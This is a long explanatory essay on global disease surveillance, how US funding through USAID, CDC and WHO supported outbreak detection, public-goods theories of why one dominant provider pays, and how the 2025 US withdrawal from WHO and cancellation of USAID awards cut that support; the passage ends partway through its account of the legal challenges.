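# The United States Retreat from Global Disease Surveillance in 2025 and the Risk of Relying on One Dominant Provider

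## How an outbreak becomes known, and who paid for the system before 2025

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection of information about illness so that health authorities can notice an outbreak and act while it is still small. Within a country, the health ministry does most of this work. Across borders, it depends on a loose network of ministries, laboratories, charities and foreign aid agencies, centered on the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency founded in 1948. Early warning of an epidemic is a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country whether or not that country paid for it. For more than two decades, the United States was the largest government donor to this work, mainly through the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the United States began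 to leave WHO and dismantled USAID.

How much that mattered depends on which parts of the system American money, people and laboratories supported. The easiest way to find them is to follow one patient.

### One death, followed to Geneva

In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a farmer in a rural district of Central Africa falls ill with fever, vomits for several days, begins to bleed and dies. The steps that turn such a death into an international warning make up the detection chain: someone notices the illness, a sample is taken and transported, a laboratory confirms the cause, the state notifies WHO, and others act. The detection delay is the time between the first human infection and laboratory confirmation.

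A nurse at a health post, or a community health worker who hears about a funeral, is usually the first to notice an outbreak. Early Ebola looks much like malaria, so a single patient may not raise suspicion, and if the family never goes to a clinic, the health system may learn nothing until a second or third relative falls ill. The state normally pays the nurse. Community volunteers often work for little or no pay, and foreign donors have paid for much of their training. *U.S. Government Support for Global Health Security* (2024), the White House's last annual report on the subject under President Biden, describes a USAID project with the Red Cross federation in seven countries. The community members it trained raised more than 3,800 alerts in 2023, for illnesses including measles, yellow fever and rabies in animals.

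The nurse then has to tell somebody who can act. In Uganda, as CDC described the system, health facilities report to a national emergency operations centre, which sends responders to collect samples and advise staff. This step fails for ordinary reasons, such as a phone without credit, a paper form left in a district office, or an official who does not want to raise a false alarm. Ministries pay the officials, but donors have often paid for the centres and software. In Kenya, CDC supported 30 new regional operations centres, which cover half the population.

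Someone must then take blood or a swab from the dead person or a sick relative without catching the disease. If the body has already been buried, there may be nothing to test, and investigators have to look for the next patient. In Uganda, more than 900 laboratory workers in high-risk districts and regions received American-supported training in handling suspected Ebola samples safely.

The sample has to stay cold on its way to a laboratory that can test it, which may be a day's drive away or more. Guinea arranged this cheaply, with American support, by using drivers' unions and motorbike couriers who already worked the routes, and the couriers delivered every specimen within 24 hours at the right temperature. Sample transport is vulnerable because a ministry short of cash can easily leave fuel and fares unpaid. *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025), by the American health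 policy research organisation KFF, lists sample transport and phone plans for contact tracers (the people who look for everyone a patient may have infected) among the things USAID was paying for when the money stopped.

At the laboratory, a technician looks for the genetic material of a virus. This takes electricity, trained staff, chemical supplies and a test designed for the right virus, since a negative result for the wrong one can end the investigation. The host government usually owns the building and pays the staff, while outsiders have supplied much of the equipment and training. The laboratory's distance from the outbreak also matters. When Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, appeared in Tanzania for the first time in 2023, the health ministry confirmed it with a mobile laboratory already stationed in the affected region. By contrast, *Global Health Security* (2021), a report by the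 US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, shows a damaged outside door and exposed wiring at a veterinary laboratory in Ethiopia.

After a positive test result, responsibility passes from health workers to the state. The International Health Regulations, binding rules that 196 states have adopted, require governments to report events that may become international emergencies. WHO's *Reporting events* explains that a country should assess an event within 48 hours using four fixed questions: whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. The state must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes, and in every case for a few diseases, such as smallpox and new human strains of influenza.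 It must do so within 24 hours of its assessment, through a designated office called the National Focal Point. The amended text of the regulations that the Council of the EU published keeps the 24-hour deadline.

This step costs almost nothing, since a focal point needs little more than a few officials and a telephone, and each government pays for its own. But a government may choose not to report an outbreak, because doing so could lose it tourists and export markets, and the regulations carry no penalty for silence. As a partial remedy, WHO can ask a government to confirm or deny an outbreak it has heard about from the press or from doctors. Between 2022 and 2024, the US health department sponsored a project to improve these exchanges in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, but even there governments answered only 55% of the requests on time, according to the White House.

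Once WHO has the notification, its regional offices pass the information to other states, its experts help judge the risk, and its Director-General may declare an international emergency. Neighbours can then watch their borders, and donors can send teams and supplies. WHO pays for the first days of the response from a contingency fund and appeals to donors for the rest. It cannot enter a country uninvited or compel other states to follow its advice, so even a timely alert may change little. An outbreak can also prove less serious than feared. In 2023 Cambodia found H5N1 bird flu in a father and daughter, raising fears that the virus was passing between people. Investigators traced the infections to sick and dead poultry, and genetic sequencing showed that the virus differed from the strain then spreading among birds worldwide.

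Speed is the usual test of the whole chain. CDC promotes a target known as 7-1-7, which allows seven days to detect a suspected outbreak, one to notify the public health authorities and seven to complete an initial response. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Global Health Security Annual Report* (2024) credits the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an American partner since 2015, with detecting an Ebola outbreak in 48 hours in 2022 and containing it after five deaths. Holding the toll to five is impressive, but the 48-hour figure is harder to use, because a count that starts when a patient reaches a clinic is far shorter than one that starts with the first infection. Only the count from first infection measures the detection delay, and that is what matters to a neighbouring country.

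### WHO's two kinds of income

WHO is at the end of this chain and owns very little of it. Its constitution makes it the "directing and coordinating authority" on international health work. It sets standards, advises governments and organises help in emergencies, but it does not generally pay for a country's clinics or laboratories. Its budget is small for this mandate. In a study of WHO's finances, Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer put its budget for the two years 2018–19 at $4.4 billion and CDC's at $6.5 billion.

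*Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) also traces how WHO's funding came to carry conditions. WHO has two main kinds of income. Assessed contributions are membership dues, calculated mainly from the size of a country's economy, and WHO may spend them as its members collectively decide. Voluntary contributions are gifts from governments, foundations, companies and other bodies. In the 1970s dues supplied three quarters of WHO's revenue. In the early 1980s the member states stopped raising dues except for inflation, and in 1993 they ended the inflation adjustment too. Gifts overtook dues around that time, and by 2020–21 dues covered only 12% of the budget.

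According to WHO, donors tightly restricted 87% of its voluntary funding in 2022–23 to particular programmes and spending periods. Another 6% was partly flexible, and only 6.6% had no conditions.

It would be easy to read this as a complaint about paperwork (WHO signed 1,300 separate agreements for such gifts in 2021), but the conditions settle what the organisation can do. When one programme has more than it needs and another has too little, WHO often cannot move the surplus, and its secretariat has described the underfunded areas that result as ["pockets of poverty"](#) 

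in a paper for a WHO working group on financing. The COVID-19 pandemic gave an extreme example. Contributions in 2020–21 ran about $2.2 billion above the approved budget, and Iwunna and colleagues found that none of the extra money went to the base programmes, the part of the budget that carries WHO's ordinary work. A donor that ties its gifts therefore gains influence over priorities that no vote of the members gave it. The members have seen the problem. They agreed in 2022 to raise dues until these cover half of the base budget by 2030, and they have since approved two increases of 20%.

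### What the United States supplied

Dues and gifts from the United States made up 15.6% of WHO's revenue in 2022–23, the largest share of any donor, according to KFF's fact sheet *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2017, since updated). CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, puts the total at $1.28 billion over the two years. The United States paid 22% of all membership dues, the maximum the rules allow, which came to between $109 million and $122 million a year from 2017 to 2024. Its gifts varied far more, from $105 million in 2020 to $694 million in 2022.

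WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) records $447.0 million from the United States in 2024. About $171 million was for outbreaks and crises, $169 million for other specified purposes and $105 million for a group of special programmes, mainly work on polio. Two research programmes received the small remainder. None of the money went into WHO's flexible accounts or the contingency fund that pays for the first days of a response. Britain gave $239.6 million, a little over half as much, and put $189.3 million of it into WHO's most flexible account. The United States provided nearly a quarter of all that WHO received for outbreaks and crises that year, more than its 15.6% share suggests, but hardly any of the money that WHO could move around.

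Most American spending on surveillance never passed through WHO, however. The United States worked directly with individual governments on global health security, which covers the capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security* shows that this budget rose in response to major outbreaks. It jumped to $1.34 billion in fiscal year 2015 after Ebola in West Africa, was between $400 million and $500 million in the years just before COVID-19, and jumped again to $1.67 billion in 2021. In fiscal year 2024, direct country-to-country funding was $1.25 billion. The United States gave a further $250 million to the Pandemic Fund, an international fund for preparedness that it had helped to launch in 2022, and $100 million to a coalition that finances vaccine development.

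As funding grew, the number of countries with formal partnerships rose from 17 in 2014 to more than 50 in 2024. Each partnership covered at least five technical areas, such as laboratories, surveillance or the health workforce, with the stated aim that the country would eventually manage without American support. Partner countries were chosen partly on need. *Putting America First by Stopping Outbreaks at Their Source*, from AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, lists travel and trade links with the United States among the criteria.

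USAID and CDC did most of the work, and their roles appeared to overlap considerably. USAID committed about $655 million from fiscal year 2015 to 2019 funds, and CDC about $596 million. When GAO auditors asked how the agencies avoided duplicating work, officials gave the example of a laboratory, where USAID would help with the facility and deal with the ministries while CDC trained the technicians. USAID worked on dangerous pathogens in animals as well as people and ran large projects through contractors and charities. CDC contributed its own scientists, ran a centre that watched for outbreaks around the clock, and trained field epidemiologists, who trace outbreaks from case to case. In Cameroon, the training programme supported more than 90% of field investigations into outbreaks such as cholera and measles. By fiscal year 2023, USAID's share was much larger, at $900 million against $293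 million for CDC. The Defense Department had a smaller role, which included army and navy laboratories in several foreign countries.

Much of the money also never entered a partner government's budget. KFF's *10 Key Facts About the U.S. Global Health Response* reports that US non-governmental organisations received 45% of the $10.6 billion that the US government committed to outside recipients in fiscal year 2022. These figures cover all American global health aid, which is far larger than the health security part. A ministry could therefore have a working courier service or surveillance office for years without having to fund it.

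### What the scores measured

KFF says that American investment produced measurable gains, citing improvement in 9 of 15 technical areas in partner countries between 2018 and 2023. The underlying scores, published in the White House's annual report, are weaker evidence than this suggests. They cover the 25 countries that had received at least two years of support, and they come from a questionnaire that governments fill in about themselves every year. The questionnaire covers only 12 of the 15 areas. Scores rose in nine of those, stayed flat in one and fell slightly in two.

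On a scale of one to five, the average score for surveillance rose from 3.2 to 3.7 and the average for managing emergencies rose from 2.4 to 3.2. The laboratory average fell from 3.4 to 3.2, although a change in how that measure was defined probably explains some of the drop. The White House calls holding or raising scores through a pandemic an accomplishment, which seems fair.

The scores do not show how much of the gain came from American support, because there is no comparison with similar countries that had no partnership, and COVID-19 pushed governments everywhere to spend on laboratories and emergency centres in the same years. In an earlier set of assessments, in 2019, American teams based in 17 countries did the scoring instead of the governments, but those teams were judging their own programmes. Capacity scores also do not predict performance very well. After COVID-19, an independent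 international panel concluded that existing measures of preparedness had taken too little account of political leadership and public trust.

The biggest gap was in the countries' ability to continue if the support ended. The American target was "demonstrated capacity", level four of five, which by definition includes a secure source of funding. By their own assessment, only five of the 25 countries had reached that level in five or more areas by 2023, and another five were close. Fifteen had reached it in surveillance, five in laboratories, and two each in financing and human resources.

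### Four separate inputs

The farmer's case requires money, trained staff, laboratories and authority. These are easy to confuse because the United States supplied so much of the first three, and in the same places, but it had very little authority. An American grant could pay the courier, an American scientist could train the technician and an American supplier could provide the test, but the government of the country where the farmer died still decided whether to notify WHO, which had the legal right to receive the notification. Inside WHO the United States had one vote, as did Belize, whose dues for 2022–23 were $9,970 against an American bill of $219.3 million.

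Membership did bring another kind of access. American officials worked on secondment at WHO's headquarters and regional offices, and American scientists joined its missions, including the one to China in February 2020. Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, said Americans would not have had the chance to work in countries with outbreaks if they had not been part of the WHO team. Money alone does not buy a place on such a mission, because the host government has to agree to let the team in.

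The inputs also differ in how quickly somebody else can supply them. Another donor can replace a grant within a budget year if it is willing. Training a field epidemiologist in the full programme takes about two years, and building a laboratory that other countries trust takes longer. Authority requires a treaty, or at least an agreement that a government is willing to sign, and a donor cannot buy WHO's position under the regulations.

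## Why one large country pays for a shared good, and how such provision fails

Early warning of an epidemic is a global public good, so every government has a reason to free ride, or benefit while others pay. The United States had the same reason but paid anyway. The usual explanation is hegemonic provision, in which one dominant state supplies most of a shared good because its own benefit exceeds the cost.

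The opening chapter of Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), "A Theory of Groups and Organizations", explains why one member of a group may provide a shared good alone. Let V be the good's value to the whole group, F the fraction of that value one member receives, and C the cost. If F × V is larger than C, that member gains by providing the good even if nobody else pays. Olson called a group with at least one such member "privileged". The member still buys less than would be best for the group, because it stops when its own fraction of the extra benefit no longer covers the extra cost, and that fraction is less than one.

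Suppose a basic surveillance network costs $1 billion a year and prevents $10 billion in epidemic losses worldwide, while improving it would cost another $1 billion and prevent another $3 billion in losses. One large country would suffer 25% of any losses, five middle-sized countries 8% each, and everyone else the remaining 35%. The large country pays for the basic network because it gains $2.5 billion from it. It doesn't pay for the improvement, from which it would gain only $0.75 billion, although the world as a whole would gain three times the cost. A middle-sized country gains $0.8 billion from the basic network, which is too little to justify buying it alone, and it already benefits for free from the one the large country funds.

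Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, without meaning the word as a moral judgement. He thought it might explain why large countries paid so much of the cost of the United Nations and NATO, and why international organisations constantly complained of too little money. He also expected very large groups to provide no shared good unless someone coerced or separately rewarded their members. Nearly 200 equal states would be in that position, but real states are so unequal that a single government may find the good worth buying.

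The theory describes voluntary payments, so it applies more to American gifts to WHO and direct work with other governments than to membership dues, which follow a formula. Olson also conceded that his simple version goes too far, because a member that has already paid heavily feels poorer and is less willing to buy more. The United States, for example, never came close to paying for all of WHO's work.

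### Goods that depend on the weakest contributor

In Olson's model, countries contribute to a pool, and a dollar from one makes up for a dollar missing from another. Surveillance often works differently. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described goods whose level depends on the smallest contribution. His example was a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own stretch of shore, so the height of the lowest section determines whether the island floods.

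Disease surveillance is close to a "weakest-link" good, whose overall level depends on the smallest contribution. If a virus circulates for two months in a district with no working laboratory, excellent laboratories elsewhere cannot recover the lost time. They may still catch the first exported case quickly, so surveillance is what economists call a "weaker-link" good, in which the smallest contribution counts most but the others count too. In some parts of the work, the best contribution matters most, because one capable laboratory can design a test for a new virus that everyone can use.

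Once a rich country has decent surveillance at home, another dollar may make it safer if spent in rural Uganda than in Ohio, which gives it a selfish reason to pay for other countries' laboratories. The weakest country often lacks the money for its own surveillance, so it is not free riding. Olson's formula misses this because it compares a member's benefit with the cost and ignores whether the member can pay. If a funder leaves, its replacement has to pay for the same district, because more spending on European laboratories would not restore a missing courier in Central Africa.

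*Transnational Public Goods* (2001), a game-theory paper on cooperation between countries, finds that leadership and suitable institutions can produce more cooperation than countries reach by acting separately, both on weaker-link goods and on goods that depend mostly on the best contributor. However, its basic model assumes identical players, and the hardest problem in surveillance is that countries differ so much.

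### Whether the system needs a leader

The economist Charles Kindleberger applied Olson's logic to the world economy. According to Cohen's chapter *A Really Big Question* (2008), he had helped to prepare the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, and had seen how much a dominant state could do. In *The World in Depression* (1973) he argued that economic stability is a public good and that, for the world economy to be stable, "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer." That country has to keep its market open to imports, lend long-term when others stop, and supply cash in a crisis. Britain had filled this role in the late nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. Kindleberger blamed the depth of the Great Depression on the lack of a stabilizer between those periods, when Britain was no longer able to fill the role and the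 United States was unwilling to.

The political scientist Robert Keohane, who disagreed with the idea, named it hegemonic stability theory. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, summarised it as the view that a concentration of power in one dominant state helps strong international rules to develop. Two periods with a leader and one without are little evidence for it. The theory became popular in the 1970s and 1980s because many scholars thought the United States was becoming too weak to lead, but Cohen reports that they had greatly exaggerated the decline. Kindleberger's original case is more useful for disease surveillance, because the United States in 1931 had the means to lead and chose not to. That is much closer to what happened in 2025 than a gradual loss of power would be.

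*A Simple Analytic of a Selfish Hegemon* (Hamada, 1995), a working paper partly funded by USAID, shows how strongly the supply of a shared good depends on the leader's size. It compares the world to a manor, where a lord who owns most of the land pays for irrigation and roads out of self-interest and the small farmers use them free. If his holding shrinks, he pays for less. In the paper's model, two countries have equally rich citizens, and each government decides what share of income to give while taking the other's contribution as given. The best outcome for everyone is that both give a third. But when the smaller country has two fifths of the population or less, its best choice is to give nothing, and the larger country gives a third of its own income alone. Total giving is then 30% of world income if the leader has 90% of the population and 20% if it has 60%, against an ideal of 33%.

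Under the same formulas, if the leader stops paying, the smaller country starts to give a third of its own income. The supply then falls from 0.20 to 0.13 if the leader had 60% of the population, and from 0.27 to 0.07 if it had 80%. The loss is therefore larger when the leader is more dominant, even when everyone else responds sensibly. Real governments are more generous than this model predicts. Britain was a major donor to WHO in 2024, although on Hamada's assumptions a country of its size would have given nothing.

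In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), the political scientist Duncan Snidal objected that the theory holds only if states cannot act collectively, an assumption he thought was probably false. In his models, a dominant power's decline can leave the world as a whole better off and divide the gains more attractively. The invented example above shows how. If the large country leaves, the five middle-sized ones can share the $1 billion cost of the basic network, each paying $0.2 billion for a benefit of $0.8 billion. Once they have set up a joint fund, each can pay another $0.2 billion for the better network and gain a further $0.24 billion in benefit. They could have bought this improvement earlier, but a net gain of $0.04 billion each might not have justified the effort of organising. Once the large country leaves, they have to organise anyway, so the world ends up with a better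 network than the one the large country bought.

Agreeing to share the cost is harder than the sums suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that members of a subgroup like this face their own collective action problem, and that they cannot punish outsiders by withdrawing without hurting themselves. Any two of the five countries could profitably fund the basic network, so each can hope that two of the others will do it. In what Olson called an "intermediate" group like this, no member gains enough to pay alone, so the good may or may not be provided, and it never is without some coordination. An outbreak can start before the countries agree on who pays.

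In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane judged that the United States had become less willing to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan, and that neither was likely to take over its role soon. He still expected rules and institutions to sustain cooperation. States that deal with one another repeatedly have a reason to keep their promises, since those that cheat lose cooperation later, and institutions make it easier to negotiate agreements and see who is keeping them. Kindleberger, who reviewed the book in *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation* (1986), called the survival of cooperative habits a hope in *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988), and predicted an uncertain path instead.

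Keohane's argument applies much better to the authority behind surveillance than to its money, staff or laboratories. If the largest donor leaves, the remaining members still have a duty to notify WHO, and fulfilling it costs little. But that duty does not provide money for expenses such as couriers' fuel.

### Five ways the provision fails

The provider's priorities can change while the threat stays the same. In the invented example, the large country buys the network as long as its government believes the country would suffer more than 10% of the losses. If a new government puts the figure at 8%, the network loses its entire budget, although the virus is as dangerous as before. Hamada argues that the United States had always acted in its own interest, which for some decades roughly coincided with the world's. Kindleberger complained that presidential campaigns pull public attention away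 from international responsibilities. American spending on health security already rose and fell with public fear, so a long quiet period always put it at risk.

Other countries may also never build the capacity, because another country already supplies it. Olson observed that once a smaller member gets the good free from the largest, it already has more than it would have bought and has no reason to buy any itself. A finance minister who expects a foreign agency to pay for test supplies next year can reasonably spend the money on schools. Few of the American partner countries rated their own financing as secure in 2023. Free riding may explain part of that, but poverty probably explains more. The difference matters when the leader stops paying, because only governments that had the money all along can start to pay.

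Sometimes nobody knows how much depends on one funder. In a hypothetical district, a charity runs the couriers, a university trains the technicians, a UN project supplies the reporting software and a private contractor buys the test kits. The ministry counts four supporters. If three of them get their money from the same foreign government, that government is the district's dominant funder, meaning that the system could not run as before if it left. Olson pointed out that whether members of a group notice one another's contributions depends on how much information the group arranges to publish. The American practice of paying through charities and contractors made dependence on the United States easy to miss.

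Leaving is much quicker than rebuilding. A government can end a grant with a letter, and within weeks the couriers have found other work. Starting again means hiring and training people, renewing contracts and regaining the trust of health officials. In Olson's account, any organisation has a minimum cost before it delivers anything, so the first unit of a shared good costs far more than later ones. A donor that could afford to keep a network running may therefore be unable to restart it. Recovery takes longer when no other country is willing to step in. In 1988 Kindleberger saw a faltering leader with "no heir apparent", since Germany and Japan showed little wish to take over.

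Finally, the provider may stay and attach new conditions. Cohen distinguishes Kindleberger's benevolent leader, who accepts an unfair share of the cost, from the coercive leader other scholars described, who uses economic power for its own benefit and may threaten to cut off trade or investment. Olson doubted that a large member could make such threats work, because it loses more than anyone else if it supplies less of the good. His argument holds for disease warnings, because nobody can exclude a neighbour from them, but it is much weaker for the laboratories and other inputs that produce the warnings. A donor can withdraw funding from one country's laboratory and keep funding the next country's, and the first country loses far more than the donor does. A provider can therefore use these inputs to bargain for its own benefit.

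### One funder against ten

Suppose, with invented figures, that a network relies on a single funder that has a 5% chance of leaving in any year. The network then also has a 5% chance of losing more than half its budget in any year.

Now suppose the network has ten equal funders, each with the same 5% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. The network loses more than half its budget only if at least six leave in the same year. The chance of exactly six leaving is 210 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95⁴, where 210 is the number of ways to choose six funders out of ten. Adding the chances for seven, eight, nine and ten brings the total to 0.0000028, or about 3 in a million. The expected loss is the same in both cases, 5% of the budget a year.

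Spreading the funding does not reduce the average loss, but it replaces a rare catastrophe with frequent small losses. At least one of the ten funders leaves in about 40% of years, and each one that leaves takes a tenth of the budget. A manager with ten funders therefore deals with losses often and can usually cope with them, while a manager with a single funder gets little practice because 19 years in 20 are uneventful.

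The figure of 3 in a million holds only if funders leave independently of one another, which is doubtful. Donors face the same recessions and wars, and several large ones cut their aid in 2025 as the United States was withdrawing. Olson also noted that if one member of a fairly small group stops paying, the cost to each of the others rises noticeably, and they may stop too. Suppose that one year in fifty brings a shared shock in which each funder has a 60% chance of leaving, and that the chance in other years is 3.9%, which keeps each funder's average at 5%. The chance of losing more than half the budget is then about 1.3% a year. That is about a quarter of the risk with a single funder, but more than 4,000 times the risk with independent funders.

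Donors can also respond to another donor's cuts by giving more. In Hamada's model, when one contributor gives less, another that is already paying makes up two thirds of the shortfall. The mathematics cannot settle whether actual governments would fill the gap or follow each other out.

The time it takes to replace a funder also matters. A funder with a 5% yearly chance of leaving stays for 20 years on average. If replacing it takes four years, the network is out of action for four years in every 24, or about 17% of the time. If a reserve fund or a standby donor cuts the gap to one year, the figure falls below 5%. Preparing for a funder's exit can therefore make a system much safer, even without adding permanent funders.

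### The case for a single provider

Letting one country supply so much was not necessarily a mistake, and the clearest advantage is speed. Kindleberger noted that a lender in a financial crisis may have to act within hours, while the International Monetary Fund was slow to make decisions. He preferred informal lending between central banks, but even that could fail if one leading bank seemed to be holding back. Epidemics also call for speed, and an agency that already has staff, money and permission can send a team while a committee of donors is still dividing the cost.

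A large provider also spreads its fixed costs. One training programme for fifty countries can cost much less than fifty separate ones, and Olson expected such economies of scale in organisation generally. Common standards are also easier to establish. If one agency trains the technicians and supplies the tests, a positive result means the same thing in every country it serves. If ten donors each use their own reporting system, a district nurse may have to fill in ten forms. Kindleberger counted setting standards, and getting others to follow them, among the leader's basic duties.

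The most serious argument for relying on one dominant provider is that the good might never have been provided without it. Webb and Krasner (1989) set out the reasoning in *Hegemonic stability theory*: in a world of only small and medium-sized countries, each hopes that another will provide the good, so too little of it is provided. Comparing one funder with ten assumes that ten funders exist. If a ten-funder network had only an even chance of ever starting, a single funder with a 5% yearly chance of leaving would remain the more reliable choice for 13 years. The benefits from those years would also outlast the funding, since closing a laboratory in 2025 does not undo its help in stopping an outbreak in 2018.

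This defence is stronger for building a network than for running it indefinitely. Small contributors struggle to meet the start-up cost, and a leader is hardest to replace at that stage. Running costs are lower and easier to divide, so one country could pay for the laboratory and the training, then pass the cost of salaries and supplies to the host government and other donors in stages. The American partnerships had roughly that aim. But as long as the leader keeps paying, the others have no pressing reason to take over, and the leader has good reason not to force them to, because it wants the outbreaks caught.

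## How the United States withdrew, from January 2025 to the end of 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump set aside the plan for a gradual handover. He signed two executive orders, instructions to the federal government that need no vote in Congress. One began the American exit from WHO, and the other froze foreign aid.

### Two orders on one day

Executive Order 14155, *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025), began a legal exit that required a year's notice. Trump had also given notice in July 2020, but President Biden retracted it in January 2021, before the year was up. The rest of the order needed no waiting period. Trump told the Secretary of State and the budget director to stop future transfers of money and support to WHO, recall the American staff and contractors who worked with it, and find other partners for what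 it had been doing. American negotiators also had to leave the talks on a new pandemic agreement and on amendments to the International Health Regulations.

The United States formally remained a member of WHO throughout 2025 but neither paid nor took part. Early that year, WHO was already describing a smaller budget that left out American dues.

In Executive Order 14169, published in the Federal Register as *Reevaluating and Realigning United States Foreign Aid* (2025), Trump called the foreign aid bureaucracy in many cases "antithetical to American values". He paused new commitments and payments for 90 days while officials reviewed the programmes, and he allowed the Secretary of State to grant exceptions. On 24 January, Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a memo to carry out the order, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The next day, contractors of USAID's global health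 bureau received stop-work orders, which leave a contract in force but forbid any work under it.

### What happened to the exceptions

The fullest account of the next five weeks comes from Nicholas Enrich, a civil servant who became acting head of the global health bureau on 28 January. In *Statement of Nicholas Z. Enrich*, Enrich (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the stop-work orders had also removed nearly half of the bureau's own staff, because contractors filled 374 of its 783 posts. About 67 people remained by 2 March, when the agency put Enrich on leave.

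On 28 January Rubio exempted "life-saving humanitarian assistance" from the freeze. Enrich's bureau took this to include emergency outbreak response, and by 10 February it had approved about 20 of the most urgent activities. The approvals achieved little because the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, had shut off access to the agency's payment system. In Uganda, which had an Ebola outbreak at the time, the International Organization for Migration was ready to expand passenger screening at Entebbe airport, but it did not start because it could not draw the advance provided for in its agreement.

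The two executive orders also conflicted. USAID had bought about 27,000 sets of protective equipment, which were in a WHO warehouse in Kenya when the outbreak began in a neighbouring country. USAID could not use the aid exemption to release them because the other order ruled out working with WHO. Enrich had been asking for permission since 4 February. On 19 February Peter Marocco, who was running USAID day to day, ordered him to move the equipment without WHO and threatened to fire him if he failed. Enrich's team then arranged for UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, to move it, but USAID cancelled its agreement with UNICEF on 26 February, while the equipment was still in the warehouse.

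By then political appointees had taken the power to approve exceptions away from the bureau. Enrich's staff asked for permission to resume 72 activities and received it for none of them. On 24 February he went through the list with two of the appointees, Mark Lloyd and Tim Meisburger. According to Enrich, they told him to deprioritise work on Ebola, mpox, polio and neglected tropical diseases, along with "any monitoring and surveillance activities", and made clear that nothing in those categories would get approval.

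This important claim depends on one man's report of a conversation. Enrich wrote the statement after losing his position, partly to answer Marocco, who had blamed the failures on "malicious over-compliance" by USAID staff. The statement is unsworn and contradicts itself in places. Enrich says that none of the Ebola activities had approval, but he also describes approving several of them himself at the start of February. He probably means that the appointees no longer recognised those approvals. Marocco told the National Security Council that he had approved every Ebola programme he was aware of.

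The outcome for surveillance was the same whichever account of the meeting is correct. Two days later, USAID issued written guidance that limited the exemption to money from PEPFAR, the American HIV programme. The same day, it cancelled nearly all the remaining global health awards.

### How much of the work USAID cancelled

USAID had been cancelling awards (its word for grants and contracts) in batches since 8 February. In its notices, it told contractors that Rubio and Marocco had found the work "not in the national interest", quoted in MPR News' *The Trump administration kills nearly all USAID programs* (2025). Enrich never learned what criteria they used. The contracts office told him it had to search the lists by keyword to find awards the agency itself needed, such as its phone service and the lease on its one remaining building.

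The reported size of the USAID cuts varies with the date. Marocco told a court in late February that Rubio had decided to eliminate about 92% of USAID's grants. On 10 March Rubio put the figure at 83% of programmes. Later that month, *The USAID awards the Trump administration killed — and kept* (Miolene, Jerving and Saldinger, 2025) counted 5,341 cancelled awards and 898 surviving ones on a list sent to Congress, or 86% cancelled.

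The number of cancelled awards is a poor measure of the work lost, because one award may be a $30 purchase and another a billion-dollar supply contract. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, therefore matched a leaked list of 5,724 cancelled awards to the government's spending records to estimate how much of the money USAID committed in fiscal year 2024 went to those awards.

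| Area of work | Committed in fiscal year 2024 | Committed to awards later cancelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza and other emerging threats | $747 million | $670 million | 90% |
| Maternal and child health | $893 million | $744 million | 83% |
| Tuberculosis | $365 million | $253 million | 69% |
| Malaria | $863 million | $343 million | 40% |
| Other public health threats | $262 million | $101 million | 38% |
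| HIV/AIDS | $5,250 million | $1,200 million | 23% |
| All USAID work | $35,439 million | $12,035 million | 34% |

The area closest to outbreak surveillance thus lost nearly all its funding, while the agency as a whole lost at least a third. The 90% refers to funding, but some later accounts, including one from the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, report it as 90% of awards, a share the Center did not estimate.

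The figure may be too low, because about a third of the cancelled money did not match anything in the spending records. It may also be too high, because USAID later restored some of the awards on the leaked list. The Center has since published updated estimates. KFF's *The USAID List of Terminated Global Health Awards* shows that some "terminated" awards had no money left to cancel, including one to the Pandemic Fund and one to the coalition that finances vaccine development. The United States gave those two bodies $350 million in fiscal year 2024. If all of that money falls under pandemic influenza and emerging threats, excluding it leaves $397 million, of which the cancelled awards account for $320 million, or about 81%. That is still a far deeper cut than malaria or HIV programmes took.

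The same problem affects the government's claimed savings of nearly $60 billion for USAID and the State Department together. The Center found that more than three quarters of the money committed to the five largest cancelled USAID awards had already been paid out.

The administration then closed the agency, although Congress had passed no law to abolish it. The administration fired about 5,500 USAID employees or placed them on leave, by the Quincy Institute's count, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio also took the title of USAID administrator. On 1 July 2025 USAID stopped running aid programmes, and the State Department took over those that survived.

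CDC kept its legal existence but lost staff. In March 2025 its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), announced that it would cut about 2,400 CDC jobs. KFF expected the department's cuts and reorganisation to affect the global health security programmes too. The two main American surveillance agencies were therefore shrinking at the same time.

### What Congress and the courts did about the aid

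Congress had funded global health programmes at roughly $10 billion a year, and in March 2025, after most of the cancellations, it passed a spending law that kept them at the previous year's level. The Center for Global Development pointed out that the government still had to spend the money after cancelling an award, because it could give the money to somebody else. In the spring of 2025 the Center found almost no new awards from USAID or the State Department, although the database it used may have been out of date.

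In July 2025 Congress passed a law that took back about $8 billion of foreign aid it had approved earlier. This was the main cut Congress enacted that year. The executive branch decided on the freeze, the cancellations and the closure of USAID.

Several non-profit groups sued on 11 February 2025 over the suspension of aid and the dismantling of USAID, in one of two linked cases (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Global Health Council v. Trump*). Some of the evidence came from officials inside the agency, including a USAID contracting officer who testified about the freeze under penalty of perjury (Doe, 2025, *Declaration of Jessica Doe*).

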